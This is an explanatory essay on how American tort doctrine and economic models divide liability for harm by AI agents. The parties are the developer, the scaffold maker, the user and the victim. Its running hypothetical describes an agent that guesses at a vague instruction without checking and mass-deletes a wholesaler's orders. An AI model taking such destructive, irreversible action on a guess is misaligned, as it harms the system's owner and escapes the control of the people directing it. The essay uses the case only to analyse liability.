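# Dividing Fault for Harm by AI Agents among Developer, Scaffold Maker, User and Victim

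## How courts divide a loss among several careless parties

Tort law determines when one party must pay for harming another. When several careless parties cause an accident, the law of apportionment determines how much each must pay and how much of the loss stays with the victim. American courts developed most of this law in cases about car crashes and faulty machines. The same rules now bear on AI agents, which are AI models that run in a loop with tools, so they can act on other systems as well as produce text. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2025) describes systems that take an open-ended goal, draw up a plan and carry it out with little human oversight, and asks who should be liable when harm occurs. No known judgment divides the harm caused by an agent among everyone who built or used it, so the older cases are the best guide to how a court would do so.

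The harm usually involves a model, a scaffold, a prompt and a target. A developer trains and supplies the model. The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, permissions, memory and limits. The user writes the prompt. The target is the computer system on which the agent acts, and its owner is often the victim.

Suppose a freelance bookkeeper asks an agent to remove duplicate entries from a food wholesaler's order system. The prompt doesn't define a duplicate, and the model guesses when it should have checked with the bookkeeper. The scaffold lets it delete thousands of records without approval. The wholesaler has given an outside bookkeeper permission to delete anything and keeps no recent backup. By morning the orders are gone, food is rotting in the wrong warehouses, and the wholesaler has lost $1,000,000. The bookkeeper, the model's developer, the scaffold maker and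 the wholesaler could each have prevented the loss with a little more care.

### What the victim has to prove

The ordinary claim is negligence, which means failing to take the precautions a reasonable party in that position would take (due care). Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), who study how jurors assign fault for AI harms, list the usual elements: a duty, a breach of it, factual causation, a legally sufficient connection to the injury, and damages. The wholesaler must prove all five against each defendant separately.

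Duty is often easy to establish. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of American case law that many courts follow, a court presumes a duty whenever someone's conduct creates a risk of physical harm, as Stapleton (2009) explains. Rotting food is physical harm, but lost orders alone might not be. Many courts also restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, so a victim who lost only data could have trouble establishing a duty. Breach depends on what each party could reasonably have done in its position. A court might ask whether a reasonable scaffold maker would have required approval before mass deletion, and whether a reasonable user in the bookkeeper's place would have written a clearer instruction or watched the first few deletions.

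Under the "but-for" test, a defendant's careless conduct is a factual cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. The victim must show that the conduct was more likely than not a cause, which courts often express as a likelihood above fifty percent (Robertson, 2009). The Restatements of 1939 and 1965 offered a looser alternative, whether the conduct was a "substantial contributing factor". The Restatement (Third) dropped that alternative, and the highest court of Massachusetts found its reasons for doing so persuasive. According to Garmisa (2021), that court now uses the but-for test in most cases, including those with several alleged causes.

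In the wholesaler's case, all four parties pass the but-for test, including the wholesaler. A clearer prompt would have prevented the loss, and so would an approval step. The test only shows whether the loss would have happened without a party's conduct, and here each party's conduct was necessary for the loss of the whole million. Because the test can't divide the loss into shares, courts that want to do so have to compare something else, usually fault.

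Careless parties are also liable only for the kinds of harm that their conduct made foreseeable. Deleting the wrong orders is a foreseeable result of a vague instruction to delete orders. If the agent had instead sent abusive emails to the wholesaler's customers, the bookkeeper would have a decent argument that nobody writing that prompt could have expected it.

The rules below for dividing damages apply to an indivisible loss, one that can't be separated into parts with different causes. If part of a loss can be traced to its own cause, the court assigns responsibility for that part first. For example, if a scaffold bug had also wiped the wholesaler's payroll files, and no one else's carelessness had contributed, the scaffold maker alone would be liable for the loss of those files.

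### The victim's own carelessness

In November 1968, Nga Li turned left across three lanes of Los Angeles traffic. A taxi traveling at about 30 miles an hour went through a yellow light and hit the back of her car. The trial judge found both drivers negligent, so Li recovered nothing.

Under the older rule of contributory negligence, any fault of the victim barred recovery. Lawyers usually trace the rule to an English decision of 1809. Its main exception let a careless victim recover if the defendant had the "last clear chance" to avoid the accident, but this moved the whole loss to the defendant instead of dividing it. In *Li v. Yellow Cab Co* (1975), the Supreme Court of California replaced both the rule and the exception with pure comparative negligence, which reduces the victim's damages by the victim's own percentage of fault, whatever that percentage is. The court argued mainly that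 if liability rests on fault, the extent of fault should govern the extent of liability. It also argued that juries were already ignoring the bar and quietly reducing awards instead, in a way it thought haphazard. By then, twenty-five state legislatures had abandoned the old rule, and Florida's supreme court had done so in 1973.

In a hypothetical division of fault in the wholesaler's case, the wholesaler bears 20%, the model developer 25%, the scaffold maker 25% and the bookkeeper 30%. Under contributory negligence, the wholesaler gets nothing because it was careless too, so the other three parties pay nothing. Under pure comparative negligence, it is entitled to $800,000, which is its loss minus its own 20% share.

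Most legislatures chose a compromise, modified comparative negligence, which reduces damages in the same way until the victim's fault reaches a threshold, and then bars the claim. Under a 50% bar, a victim who is half at fault gets nothing, while under a 51% bar the same victim still collects half. The moral argument for a bar is that someone more at fault shouldn't recover from someone less at fault. The Supreme Court of California was not persuaded in *Li*, because the bar merely "shifts the lottery aspect" of the old rule to different ground. Under a 50% bar, the wholesaler would collect $510,000 if it were 49% at fault but nothing if it were 50% at fault. Wisconsin, long the leading example of such a system, had seen a stream of appeals over that one percentage point.

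When more than two parties are at fault, courts must decide whose fault to compare with the victim's. Wisconsin at that time compared it with each defendant's separately. If the wholesaler were instead at 28% and the developer at 22%, the wholesaler would lose its claim against the developer, even though its own share was far below half of the total. In *American Motorcycle Assn. v. Superior Court* (1978), the Supreme Court of California instead weighed the victim's negligence against the combined negligence of everyone else who contributed. That seems the better approach for agent cases, since under Wisconsin's rule a victim's chances would worsen merely because the defendants had split the work among more companies.

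### When one of the parties cannot pay

So far, every defendant has been able to pay. Now suppose the bookkeeper is judgment-proof, meaning without assets or insurance worth pursuing. Someone else must then bear the bookkeeper's $300,000 share of the loss.

Under several liability, each defendant pays only its own percentage. The wholesaler collects $250,000 each from the developer and the scaffold maker, so it bears half the loss although it was only one-fifth at fault. Under joint and several liability, the victim may collect the whole recoverable sum from any one liable defendant. The wholesaler can collect $800,000 from the developer, leaving the developer to seek the other defendants' shares from them.

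In *American Motorcycle*, California had to choose whether each careless defendant owes the whole loss or only its own share. Glen Gregos, a teenager, lost the use of his legs in a cross-country motorcycle race for novices and sued the organizers. One of them, the American Motorcycle Association, argued that after *Li* it should owe only its own percentage, and that the boy's parents, who had signed the consent form, should be liable for theirs. The majority rejected the first argument. It reasoned that assigning percentages of fault doesn't make the injury divisible, because each defendant's negligence was still a cause of all of it. It also thought a careless victim differs from a careless defendant, since the victim has failed only to look after himself, while the defendant has failed to look after others. And it did not want an injured person to be left undercompensated because one wrongdoer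 couldn't pay.

Justice Clark's dissent answers these arguments in turn. Clark wrote that the first would apply equally to a negligent victim, whose negligence is also a cause of the whole injury but whose recovery is still reduced. To the argument for protecting victims at the expense of wrongdoers, Clark replied that a negligent victim is a wrongdoer too. In Clark's example, the plaintiff is 30% at fault, one defendant 60% and another 10%. If the first defendant cannot pay, the second owes 70% of the loss despite bearing only 10% of the fault.

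Clark's first point is hard to answer. The majority's distinction between carelessness towards oneself and carelessness towards others is a stronger argument, but it fits some owners of computer systems better than others. A wholesaler without backups mostly endangers itself, while a company that protects its customers' records poorly also endangers the customers, so it can't as easily claim the milder sort of fault.

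The majority did grant the Association's second request, and this half of the decision may matter just as much to companies in a supply chain. When a defendant has paid more than its share, its claim to recover some of the money is usually called contribution, while indemnity traditionally meant shifting the entire loss. California's 1957 contribution statute split a judgment equally among the defendants it bound, regardless of fault, and the state's indemnity law shifted either the whole loss or none of it.

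The court illustrated the problem with a case in which Ford had told its dealers to recall some 1964 Thunderbirds with faulty brake lights. A dealer and leasing agency failed to call one in, the car crashed, and Ford settled with the injured customer for $72,000. When Ford tried to recover from the dealer and the agency, a court held in 1971 that it could recover nothing because it was directly at fault for failing to warn the customer itself. The court was clearly uneasy that the dealer and the agency escaped liability. A model developer that warns scaffold makers about a dangerous behavior of its model, and a scaffold maker that ignores the warning, would be in much the same position. *American Motorcycle* allowed partial indemnity in proportion to fault, so both would now pay something. Other systems still differ on this. According to FindLaw's overview of the economics, contribution shares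 are usually either equal or based on comparative fault.

A defendant can recover contribution only from parties who can pay. After paying $800,000, the developer can recover $250,000 from the scaffold maker, but its $300,000 claim against the insolvent bookkeeper is worthless. If the court leaves the bookkeeper's share with the developer, the developer bears $550,000. If the court spreads that share over both solvent defendants, each bears $400,000.

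Early settlement can shift even more of the loss onto defendants who don't settle. Under the majority's rules, the other defendants can't bring later claims against one who settles in good faith, and the victim's remaining claim falls only by the sum that defendant paid. If the scaffold maker settles for $100,000, the wholesaler can pursue the developer for the other $700,000, and the developer can't recover any of it from the scaffold maker. Clark preferred the Wisconsin rule, which reduces the victim's claim by the settling party's full share of the fault. That would cut the developer's exposure to $550,000 and give the wholesaler a reason to refuse cheap settlements.

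Clark proposed reallocating the share of a party who cannot pay among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their fault. In the wholesaler's case, the wholesaler has 20 points of fault and the two companies have 25 each, for a total of 70. The wholesaler takes on 20/70 of the bookkeeper's 30 points, about 8.6, and each company takes on about 10.7. Each company then owes roughly $357,000, and the wholesaler collects about $714,000.

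| Rule | Victim collects if the user can pay | Victim collects if the user cannot pay | Loss left with the victim if the user cannot pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contributory negligence | $0 | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Comparative negligence, several liability | $800,000 | $500,000 | $500,000 |
| Comparative negligence, reallocation | $800,000 | about $714,000 | about $286,000 |
| Comparative negligence, joint and several liability | $800,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |

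At 20% fault the wholesaler is well below either bar, so modified comparative negligence gives it the same figures as the pure form. When everyone is solvent, the wholesaler recovers $800,000 under each of the last three rules. The rules differ in who bears the shortfall when one party can't pay, and in agent cases that party will often be an individual user. The choice of rule also changes how much each party has reason to spend on safety beforehand.

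### The Restatement and the states today

By the end of the 1990s nearly every state had adopted comparative fault, but their other rules varied. In 2000 the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, published a separate volume on apportionment as part of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. For cases with several defendants, the volume sets out five "tracks" rather than a single rule, which is unusual for a Restatement. The tracks are joint and several liability, several liability, joint and several liability with reallocation, and two hybrids. One hybrid makes a defendant jointly liable only above a threshold percentage of fault, and the other makes joint liability depend on the type of damages.

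Section 8 of the same volume gives two factors for setting the percentages. The first is the nature of the party's risky conduct, including how far the party knew of the risk or was indifferent to it, and the second is the strength of the causal connection between that conduct and the harm. If the developer shipped the model after its own tests had shown that the model deletes on a guess, the first factor would increase the developer's share. The bookkeeper's vague prompt came shortly before the harm, but people write vague prompts every day, so a jury might well assign the bookkeeper less than the 30% assumed here.

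Clark thought no one could assign these percentages well. If one driver was 10 miles an hour over the limit and another 50 over, the second should clearly pay more, but a jury has no way to tell whether that means 55% or 95%. When one driver speeds and the other runs a stop signal, there is hardly a common scale for comparing them. Comparing a decision about how to train a model with a careless sentence in a prompt looks harder still. The court in *Li* had admitted the difficulty and relied on guidelines for jurors and verdict forms with specific questions. It's probably fair to treat any percentage as a rough judgment with a wide margin of error. The error matters little over most of the range, where one point of the victim's fault changes the wholesaler's entitlement by $10,000, but at a 50% bar one point changes it by half a million.

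A company's exposure therefore depends on which state's law applies. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still use contributory negligence, as does the District of Columbia for most claims. A minority of states, including California, use pure comparative negligence. Most of the others bar victims whose share of fault reaches a set threshold. Nguyen and colleagues report that 50% and 51% are the most common thresholds, both for barring victims and for making a defendant jointly liable. Florida, an early adopter of the pure form, has since 2023 barred most victims who are more than half at fault.

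Among defendants, the trend since *American Motorcycle* has been away from full joint liability. White and Williams' state-by-state chart, *Joint and Several Liability* (2020), lists Florida as entering judgment by percentage of fault, with exceptions for intentional acts and for economic damage from pollution. Georgia then had several liability with no right of contribution, since no defendant was supposed to pay more than its own share. Hawaii had generally abolished joint liability but kept it for a long list of cases. A hybrid rule that imposes joint liability only on defendants at least 51% at fault would not help the wholesaler, which would collect $500,000 because none of its three defendants comes near that share.

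West Virginia's 2005 statute was an intricate hybrid. According to *Joint and Several Liability*, a summary by the American Tort Reform Association, which campaigns for limits on such liability, defendants at 30% fault or less initially paid only their own percentage. If the victim had not been paid in full six months after the judgment, the uncollected amount could be reallocated among defendants who were at least 10% at fault and more at fault than the victim. The developer and the scaffold maker, at 25% each against the wholesaler's 20%, would both have been subject to this reallocation.

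California now applies different rules to economic and non-economic damages. Its Civil Code (reproduced by the Alexander Law Group) makes each defendant's liability for non-economic damages, such as pain and suffering, several only. A California appeals court explained in 1996 (excerpted by the legal research service Alexi) that the aim was to stop a barely culpable defendant from having to pay everything when a more culpable one became insolvent. The change does not affect economic damages, which include spoiled stock, lost sales and the cost of rebuilding a database. California's 1978 rule therefore still applies to the typical loss from an agent's mistake, and the developer could still be liable for the full $800,000.

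States disagree on two recurring questions. One is whether a jury may assign a percentage of fault to someone who is not a party to the case, a problem the court noted in *Li*. The other is whether to weigh a deliberate wrongdoer's fault against a careless party's. In *The End Game of Tort Reform*, Bublick (2003) found that this second question had come before courts in nearly half the states.

### Defective products

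The wholesaler might also have a claim against the developer under strict product liability, which requires the maker of a defective product to pay for the harm it causes even if the maker was careful. Whether a model counts as a product is disputed. If it does, it is not obvious how a jury should assign percentages of fault to a careless victim and a company whose liability doesn't depend on fault.

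The leading case is the Supreme Court of California's *Daly v. General Motors Corp* (1978). Kirk Daly's Opel hit a metal divider fence on a Los Angeles freeway, the driver's door flew open, and Daly was thrown out and died. His family claimed that an exposed button on the door latch was a design defect. The jury heard that Daly had been drunk and had used neither the seat belt nor the door lock, and it found for the defendants. The court reversed because, under the rules in force at the trial, that evidence could have led jurors to treat Daly's carelessness as a complete bar to recovery. It ruled that in later trials a victim's carelessness would reduce recovery in strict liability cases, as it already did in negligence cases.

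The objection was that this compares unlike things. The court partly agreed, saying that "equitable apportionment or allocation of loss" might be a more accurate name than comparative fault. But it saw no reason why other people should bear the part of a loss caused by the victim's own carelessness. It also pointed to shipping law, where seamen can recover for an unseaworthy vessel without proving that the owner was careless. Federal juries had been reducing those awards by the seaman's share of fault for decades without serious difficulty. On the verdict form for such cases, the jury first decides whether unseaworthiness was a cause of the injury, then whether the seaman's negligence was also a cause. If both were, the jury records the seaman's percentage of fault and, separately, the full damages, and the judge subtracts the seaman's share.

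Under the old law, a buyer who knowingly ran a risk recovered nothing in a strict liability claim, but after *Li* the same buyer lost only a percentage of the damages in a negligence claim. This supported the court's argument, because a doctrine that courts had invented to help consumers could leave them worse off. The old rule even gave manufacturers some reason to make their defects obvious.

Later in 1978, in *Safeway Stores v. Nest-Kart*, the Supreme Court of California let a negligent defendant and a strictly liable one share a loss by percentage. Texas jurors compare negligent parties and sellers of defective products together in a single question, according to *Determination of Percentage of Responsibility*, a chapter on that state's practice. They assign one set of percentages to the claimant, the defendants, anyone who has settled and any responsible third party. The developer's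 25% could then rest on a defect in the model and the scaffold maker's 25% on carelessness, and the arithmetic in the table would not change.

Some unease remains about weighing fault against non-fault. Strassfeld argues in *Causal Comparisons* that courts can avoid this by asking which cause was more important, a judgment that depends partly on which alternative course of events is closest to what actually happened. The idea is attractive for AI agents because adding an approval step to the scaffold may be a much smaller departure from the facts than training the model differently. But it would also tend to shift responsibility to the party with the easiest fix, which may not be the party that behaved worst.

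### Why the agent holds no share

The table assigns no share of the loss to the agent, although the agent deleted the orders. If a human assistant had deleted them, the wholesaler could sue the assistant, and the assistant's employer would normally be liable for the assistant's negligence as well. According to Nguyen and colleagues, however, an AI system is not a legal person under current tort doctrine, so it cannot be a defendant, bear legally relevant fault or compensate a victim. The word "agent" is a little misleading here, because in the definition from agency law that Kolt quotes, the principal and the agent are both persons and both have to agree to the arrangement.

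The percentages must therefore add up to 100 among people and companies, even if jurors feel that the software was largely to blame. Suppose the jurors' first instinct is to assign 40% to the agent, 12% to the wholesaler, 15% each to the developer and the scaffold maker, and 18% to the bookkeeper. If they spread the agent's 40 points among the others in proportion to their shares, they get the 20, 25, 25 and 30 used above. If they assign all 40 points to the developer because they hold it responsible for its model's conduct, the wholesaler's share drops to 12%. If they assign them all to the wholesaler for having let the agent in, its share rises to 52%, and in most states it recovers nothing.

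The law gives jurors no formula for moving those points, because officially the points never existed. Jurors decide whose carelessness let the agent do what it did. Sometimes nobody may have been careless. The developer tested sensibly, the scaffold had reasonable limits, and the prompt was clear, but the agent still deleted the orders. In that case, the wholesaler bears the whole $1,000,000 loss under negligence law, unless it can show that something in the chain was a defective product.

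## How each rule changes what the parties spend on safety

The rule for dividing a loss also affects how likely the loss is, because a company has more reason to spend money preventing accidents when it expects to pay a larger share of the losses. Legal scholars and economists have studied this effect since about 1970. Shavell (2005) surveys the results in *Liability for Accidents* and judges each rule by adding what everyone spends on care to the expected loss from the accidents that still happen. A better rule has a lower total. The total does not measure fairness to the victim.

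Suppose a business runs an agent for a year on someone else's computer system. Without precautions, the agent has a 10% chance of causing a $1,000,000 loss, so the expected loss is $100,000. The developer, the scaffold maker, the user and the victim can each take one precaution that costs $8,000 and cuts the probability by 2 percentage points. These numbers are illustrative. The developer might train the model to check before acting on a guess, the scaffold maker might add an approval step, the user might try the instruction on test data first, and the victim might limit what outside accounts can delete.

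Each precaution costs $8,000 and reduces expected losses by $20,000, a net saving of $12,000. If all four parties invest, the probability of harm falls to 2%. They spend $32,000 on precautions and still face $20,000 in expected losses, so the total falls from $100,000 to $52,000.

### Fixed shares

Suppose each party bears a quarter of any loss, however careful it was. The developer's share is $250,000. Its precaution lowers the chance of paying that by 2 percentage points, which saves it $5,000 on average. The precaution costs $8,000, so the developer doesn't buy it. The other three parties face the same figures, and each precaution removes 2 points whatever the others do. So nobody invests, and each party has an expected loss of $25,000. If all four had invested, each would have spent $8,000 and faced an expected loss of $5,000, for a total of $13,000.

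Economists call this dilution of liability. Changing the percentages would help only a little. A party must bear at least 40% of the loss before its $8,000 precaution pays for itself, since 40% of $20,000 is $8,000. The wholesaler's hypothetical shares of 20%, 25%, 25% and 30% are all below that level. At most two parties can reach it at once, because three shares of 40% would add up to 120%. If a court put the entire loss on the developer, only the developer would have a reason to invest.

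Holmstrom (1982), in *Moral Hazard in Teams*, studied the same problem in firms whose members share their joint output. Rasmusen (1987), in *Moral hazard in risk-averse teams*, restates the central theorem that if nobody can observe individual effort, no contract that divides the whole output among the members can lead all of them to work efficiently. A member who shirks enjoys all the saved effort but bears only part of the lost output. Similarly, a developer that skips its precaution saves $8,000 and bears only $5,000 of the $20,000 in extra losses. Holmstrom's remedy is to let an outsider take the output whenever the team falls short, so that every member loses the full amount. For accidents, that would mean charging each party the full $1 million and giving the surplus to an outsider. An ordinary damages award can't do this, because the victim receives whatever the defendants pay.

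Rasmusen found an exception for people who dislike risk. In one of his contracts, low output triggers a lottery in which one randomly chosen member loses heavily and the others gain. A member who dislikes risk will work hard to avoid the lottery. Something similar might happen under joint and several liability if nobody can predict which defendant the victim will pursue and contribution claims are worth little. A small scaffold maker that fears ruin might then pay more than $5,000 to lower its risk. But Rasmusen assumed that low output always means someone shirked, whereas an agent can cause a loss even when everyone has been careful.

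### What a negligence rule changes

Holmstrom's theorem applies when nobody can observe effort. In a negligence case, the court examines what each party did, so it can make payment depend on care. Economists usually define due care as taking every precaution that costs less than the expected loss it prevents, which here means all four precautions. Assume that courts judge this accurately and that only the negligent parties share the loss, in equal parts. Assume too that a court can't tell afterwards which missing precaution would have stopped the accident, so every negligent party contributes.

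Suppose the other three parties are careful. If the developer skips its precaution, the probability of a loss is 4%, and the developer pays the whole million because it is the only negligent party. Its expected cost is $40,000. If it takes the precaution, it spends $8,000 and owes nothing even if an accident happens. The expected cost of skipping the precaution falls to $30,000 if one other party is careless, about $26,700 if two are, and $25,000 (a quarter of the $100,000 expected loss) if all three are. These figures are all much higher than $8,000, so the developer should take the precaution whatever the others do, as should the scaffold maker and the user.

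Unlike the other three parties, the victim bears the loss when nobody is negligent. If the others are careful, spending $8,000 on precaution cuts the victim's expected loss from $40,000 to $20,000, so the victim also invests and all four parties take precautions.

*Toward an Economic Theory of Liability* (Brown 1973) proved the basic version of this result for one injurer and one victim. Shavell explains that it holds with or without a contributory negligence defense, and under comparative negligence, provided courts set due care at the right level. Contributory and comparative negligence lead to different outcomes only when both parties are careless, and neither has a reason to be careless if courts are accurate. So the choice between them, which the court faced in *Li*, doesn't affect safety in this simple model.

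Landes and Posner extended the argument to several injurers in *Joint and Multiple Tortfeasors* (1980). Shavell argues that the negligence rule works because the only careless party bears the entire loss, while strict liability divided into shares exposes each party to only part of it. Relieving the victim of its share would not solve the problem, because three strictly liable defendants with a third each would each save about $6,700 by taking care, still less than the precaution costs.

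The negligence result also requires that careful parties bear no share of the loss. *Sharing Damages Among Multiple Tortfeasors* (Kornhauser and Revesz, 1989) analyzes the effects of apportioning damages in other ways. Their later survey, *Joint Tortfeasors* (1998), describes two firms that dump waste at one landfill, where each firm's share depends on how much it dumped. Under several liability, if one firm met the legal standard, the victim can't recover that firm's share from anyone. The other firm pays for only a fraction of the extra damage it causes, so it dumps too much.

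If courts assigned each of the four parties a quarter of the loss and then excused the careful ones, a developer that was the only careless party would expect to pay $10,000 instead of $40,000. It would still buy an $8,000 precaution but not an $11,000 one, even though either would prevent far more harm than it costs. Joint and several liability would bring the developer's expected payment back to $40,000. Dividing the loss purely by fault would do the same, because careful parties would then have no share.

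### When two parties cannot pay

If each of the four parties is assigned a fixed quarter of the loss, but the scaffold maker and the user are judgment-proof, those two take no precautions because they have no money to pay damages. Their half of the loss must then fall on the developer or the victim.

Under joint and several strict liability, the developer owes three quarters of the loss. Its precaution now saves it $15,000, so it invests. The victim bears only its own quarter, so it doesn't invest. Under several liability, the victim can't collect half the loss from anyone. That leaves it with three quarters of the loss, so it invests and the developer doesn't. The probability of harm falls to 8% under both rules, but a different party pays for the precaution.

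With these numbers, Justice Clark's proposal to reallocate the missing shares among everyone else in proportion to fault prevents the most accidents, although Clark defended it as the fair rule. The developer and the victim would each bear half the loss and save $10,000 by taking care, so both would invest and the probability of an accident would fall to 6%. If precautions cost $12,000 each, however, nobody would invest under reallocation, while the developer still would under joint and several liability.

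Concentrating the loss on one company only works if that company can pay. A developer with $300,000 in assets can't lose more than $300,000, so its precaution saves it at most $6,000. Kornhauser and Revesz describe a "domino" effect in the landfill case, where one firm has no assets and dumps as much as it likes, and joint liability makes the other firm responsible for everything. If the other firm is rich, it cuts its own dumping sharply. If it is fairly poor, a leak would bankrupt it anyway, so extra waste costs it nothing and it acts as if it were insolvent too. Under several liability, it would have owed only its own share, which it could pay, so it would have had a reason to be careful. Kornhauser and Revesz conclude that neither rule is better in every case. A large model developer probably resembles the rich firm, but a start-up that sells scaffolds could easily resemble the poor one.

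Accurate negligence rules work better when some parties are insolvent, because a developer that takes care never owes the insolvent parties' shares. If the developer is careless while the victim is careful, it expects to pay $80,000 under joint and several liability, or about $26,700 under several liability, so it invests in safety under either rule. The victim also invests, because it will bear the losses that the scaffold maker and the user can't pay for. These incentives reduce the probability of harm to 6%, but they leave the victim with an expected loss of $60,000 and no one to compensate it.

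Shavell suggests several ways to deal with parties that can't pay for all the harm they cause. Voluntary liability insurance helps less than it might, because someone with $10,000 who buys $100,000 of cover is paying premiums for $90,000 of losses that would otherwise fall on other people. Legislators could require insurance, which works best when insurers can observe how careful their customers are. They could also set minimum assets for an activity, though that would exclude some people whose activity is worth the risk. Or they could hold a second party liable if it has some control over the one that can't pay, which suits scaffold makers quite well, since they can restrict what an individual user allows an agent to do. Requiring insurance without liability would achieve little. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point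 out that a company that doesn't expect liability has no reason to insure against it, and that premiums under a mandate would no longer track the real risk.

### When one precaution is enough

So far, each precaution has stopped different accidents. But precautions can also duplicate one another, as when either a clearer prompt or an approval step would have prevented the loss of the wholesaler's orders. Suppose the first precaution taken cuts the probability of an accident from 10% to 8%, and any others have no effect. One precaution is worth taking because it costs $8,000 and saves $20,000, but four cost $32,000 and still save only $20,000.

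When only one party needs to take care to prevent an accident, it should be the party that can do so most cheaply. Guido Calabresi, a founder of the economic analysis of accidents, called this party the least-cost avoider. As Shavell notes, the idea holds only if either side's precaution is sufficient by itself.

Negligence rules can now fail in two ways. If courts require every party to take its own precaution, each of the four spends $8,000 when one precaution would be enough, which wastes $24,000. If courts hold the parties liable only for accidents that a precaution would have prevented, the four share an expected loss of $20,000. Each party's expected share is $5,000, which is less than the $8,000 precaution, so nobody takes it, even though every finding of negligence is accurate. *Tortfest* (Dillbary 2013) gives the example of four bystanders who could each prevent an expected harm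 of $100 by spending $60. Each expects to pay only $25 for doing nothing, so nobody acts. With fifty bystanders, none would spend more than $2.

Placing the whole loss on one party can give that party a reason to prevent an accident when splitting the loss would give neither party enough reason. Dillbary discusses an example from Calabresi in which either the victim or the defendant could prevent an $80 accident for $60. If both expect a court to find them equally at fault under comparative negligence, each expects to bear $40, so neither spends the $60. Under contributory negligence, a careless victim bears all $80, so the victim spends the $60. Contributory negligence, the old rule that California rejected as unfair, therefore has an economic defense in this special case.

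Landes and Posner suggested a similar solution for two defendants. Suppose a gas supplier could prevent a $100 injury to a restaurant's customer with a $60 detector, and the restaurant could prevent it with a $70 fire extinguisher. Both are liable to the customer, but indemnity shifts the entire loss to the gas supplier, which has the cheaper precaution. *American Motorcycle* made it harder to shift the entire loss in California by allowing partial indemnity in proportion to fault. When an agent deletes data, the scaffold maker may well be the least-cost avoider, since one approval step can cover many models and prompts. A court would still need to know what each party's precaution costs, and putting the whole loss on the scaffold maker would not prevent any harm if it had no money.

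Dillbary also argues that dilution sometimes helps. Campers could each spend $40 to avoid starting a fire that would destroy a $90 cabin. A lone camper would take care to avoid paying $90, and two campers would still take care because each would expect to pay $45. With three campers, each would expect to pay only $30, so none would take care. This is the right outcome because three precautions would cost $120 to protect a $90 cabin. Likewise, if hundreds of users' agents share a database and any of them could ruin it, replacing the database may be cheaper than having every user check every instruction.

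### When courts misjudge fault

In the earlier case, where the precautions stop different accidents, nobody would invest under the negligence rule if juries always split the loss equally, because each party would bear a quarter of it regardless of its care. But juries don't need to be especially accurate to avoid this. If one verdict in four reflects the care each party took and the other three split the loss equally, all four parties still do better by investing. The gain is smallest for the victim when everyone else is careful. The victim then expects to pay $16,750 if it takes the precaution and $17,500 if it doesn't.

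Errors can also cause parties to spend too much. According to Shavell, a party that might be wrongly judged careless has a reason to take more than due care as a safety margin. Suppose a careful developer has a 50% chance of being wrongly found negligent after an accident, while courts correctly clear the other parties. If the chance of an accident is 2%, the developer's expected liability is $10,000. It would therefore spend $8,000 on an audit that prevents no accidents, provided the audit would convince every jury that it had been careful.

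Courts may instead set the standard too high. Suppose they require a developer to spend $25,000, although only the first $8,000 reduces the risk. A developer that spends just $8,000 would be negligent and expect to pay another $20,000 in damages, for a total of $28,000, so it complies. If courts require $35,000, the developer spends $8,000 and accepts the liability. Shavell finds more generally that injurers meet a standard that is somewhat excessive, but when it is far too high, they choose to be negligent and take only the efficient level of care.

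Some economists have defended comparative negligence as the best rule when courts make mistakes. In *The Uneasy Case for Comparative Negligence*, Bar-Gill and Ben-Shahar (2003) found a flaw in that argument and ran numerical simulations in which other rules could do better. They also disputed the claim that comparative negligence deals better with private information, such as a company's knowledge of how much care would cost it, arguing that parties with different costs can sort themselves into careful and careless under any negligence rule.

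A later paper, *Relative Fault and Efficient Negligence*, offers a narrower defense. If due care standards are too high, dividing losses by relative fault leads parties to violate them only when violation is socially desirable. If standards are too low, all the negligence rules perform equally. The paper extends the argument to contribution among defendants. The economic case for comparative negligence seems to depend on courts setting standards too high, and the fairness argument in *Li* is probably stronger.

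Victims may also be unable to prove causation. When all four parties are careless, the developer's precaution would have prevented only 2 of the 10 percentage points of risk, or one accident in five. A victim who must prove that the developer's carelessness was more likely than not a cause will therefore fail without better evidence about the particular accident. Claims against the scaffold maker and the user fail for the same reason. Even when only one party is careless, its carelessness accounts for exactly half the remaining risk, and the victim must show more than half. Shavell notes that in such cases a party that can count on staying below the threshold has no motive to reduce the risk.

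Proportional liability would instead make a negligent party pay damages in proportion to the probability that its negligence caused the harm. If all four parties were careless, the developer would owe a fifth of the loss. Its expected liability would be $20,000, the same amount its precaution would have saved. *The Robustness Case for Proportional Liability*, by Stremitzer and Tabbach, argues that this rule is also less sensitive to insolvency and to court errors such as hindsight bias.

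When an agent causes harm, it may be much easier to prove that one party's precautions would have prevented it than that another's would have. Activity logs will often show whether an approval step would have caught a deletion, but it is harder to prove what a differently trained model would have done. The ordinary standard of proof could therefore protect developers more than scaffold makers, even if both were equally careless.

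### How much people use the agent

The number of accidents also depends on how often people do something risky. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) separates this from how much care they take. Under a negligence rule, careful drivers owe nothing for the accidents that still happen, so they have no reason to consider those accidents when deciding whether to drive. Careful taxi firms likewise leave the cost of these accidents out of their fares, and passengers take too many rides. Under strict liability, the firms would have to pay for the accidents and would include that cost in their fares.

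Suppose one more deployment of the agent would bring its developer, scaffold maker and user $40,000 in benefits. All four parties will take due care, and the victim is a stranger. Under negligence, the three defendants would not be liable for the victim's loss, so they count only the $24,000 they must spend on precautions and go ahead. But the victim must also spend $8,000 on precautions and bear an expected loss of $20,000, which brings the total cost to $52,000. If the defendants had to pay for that loss, their cost would be $44,000 and they would cancel the deployment. The number of times the activity is carried out may matter more for agents than for taxis, since a user can start hundreds of runs at little cost.

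Victims also choose how much to expose themselves to risk. Under strict liability with a contributory negligence defense, a careful pedestrian is fully compensated and so has no reason to walk less on dangerous streets. Similarly, a company that was always compensated might connect too many of its systems to agents. Shavell proved that no rule based on care levels and harm can lead both sides to the right level of activity, because each side would have to bear the entire loss. This resembles the obstacle in Holmstrom's theorem. Strict liability is preferable when injurers' activity matters more than victims', as it probably does when the victims have little control over which companies let agents handle their data. However, if several companies share the liability, each one's incentives are still diluted.

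### Who can reach an agreement

Under fixed quarters, the developer and the scaffold maker together bear half the loss. Each precaution then saves them $10,000 jointly, so they come out $4,000 ahead if they agree that each will take its own. A simple indemnity secures only one precaution. If the developer promises to cover the scaffold maker's share of the loss, the developer's saving rises to $10,000 and it invests, but the scaffold maker no longer bears any loss and doesn't invest. To get both precautions, the companies need a contract that requires them and a way to check each other's compliance.

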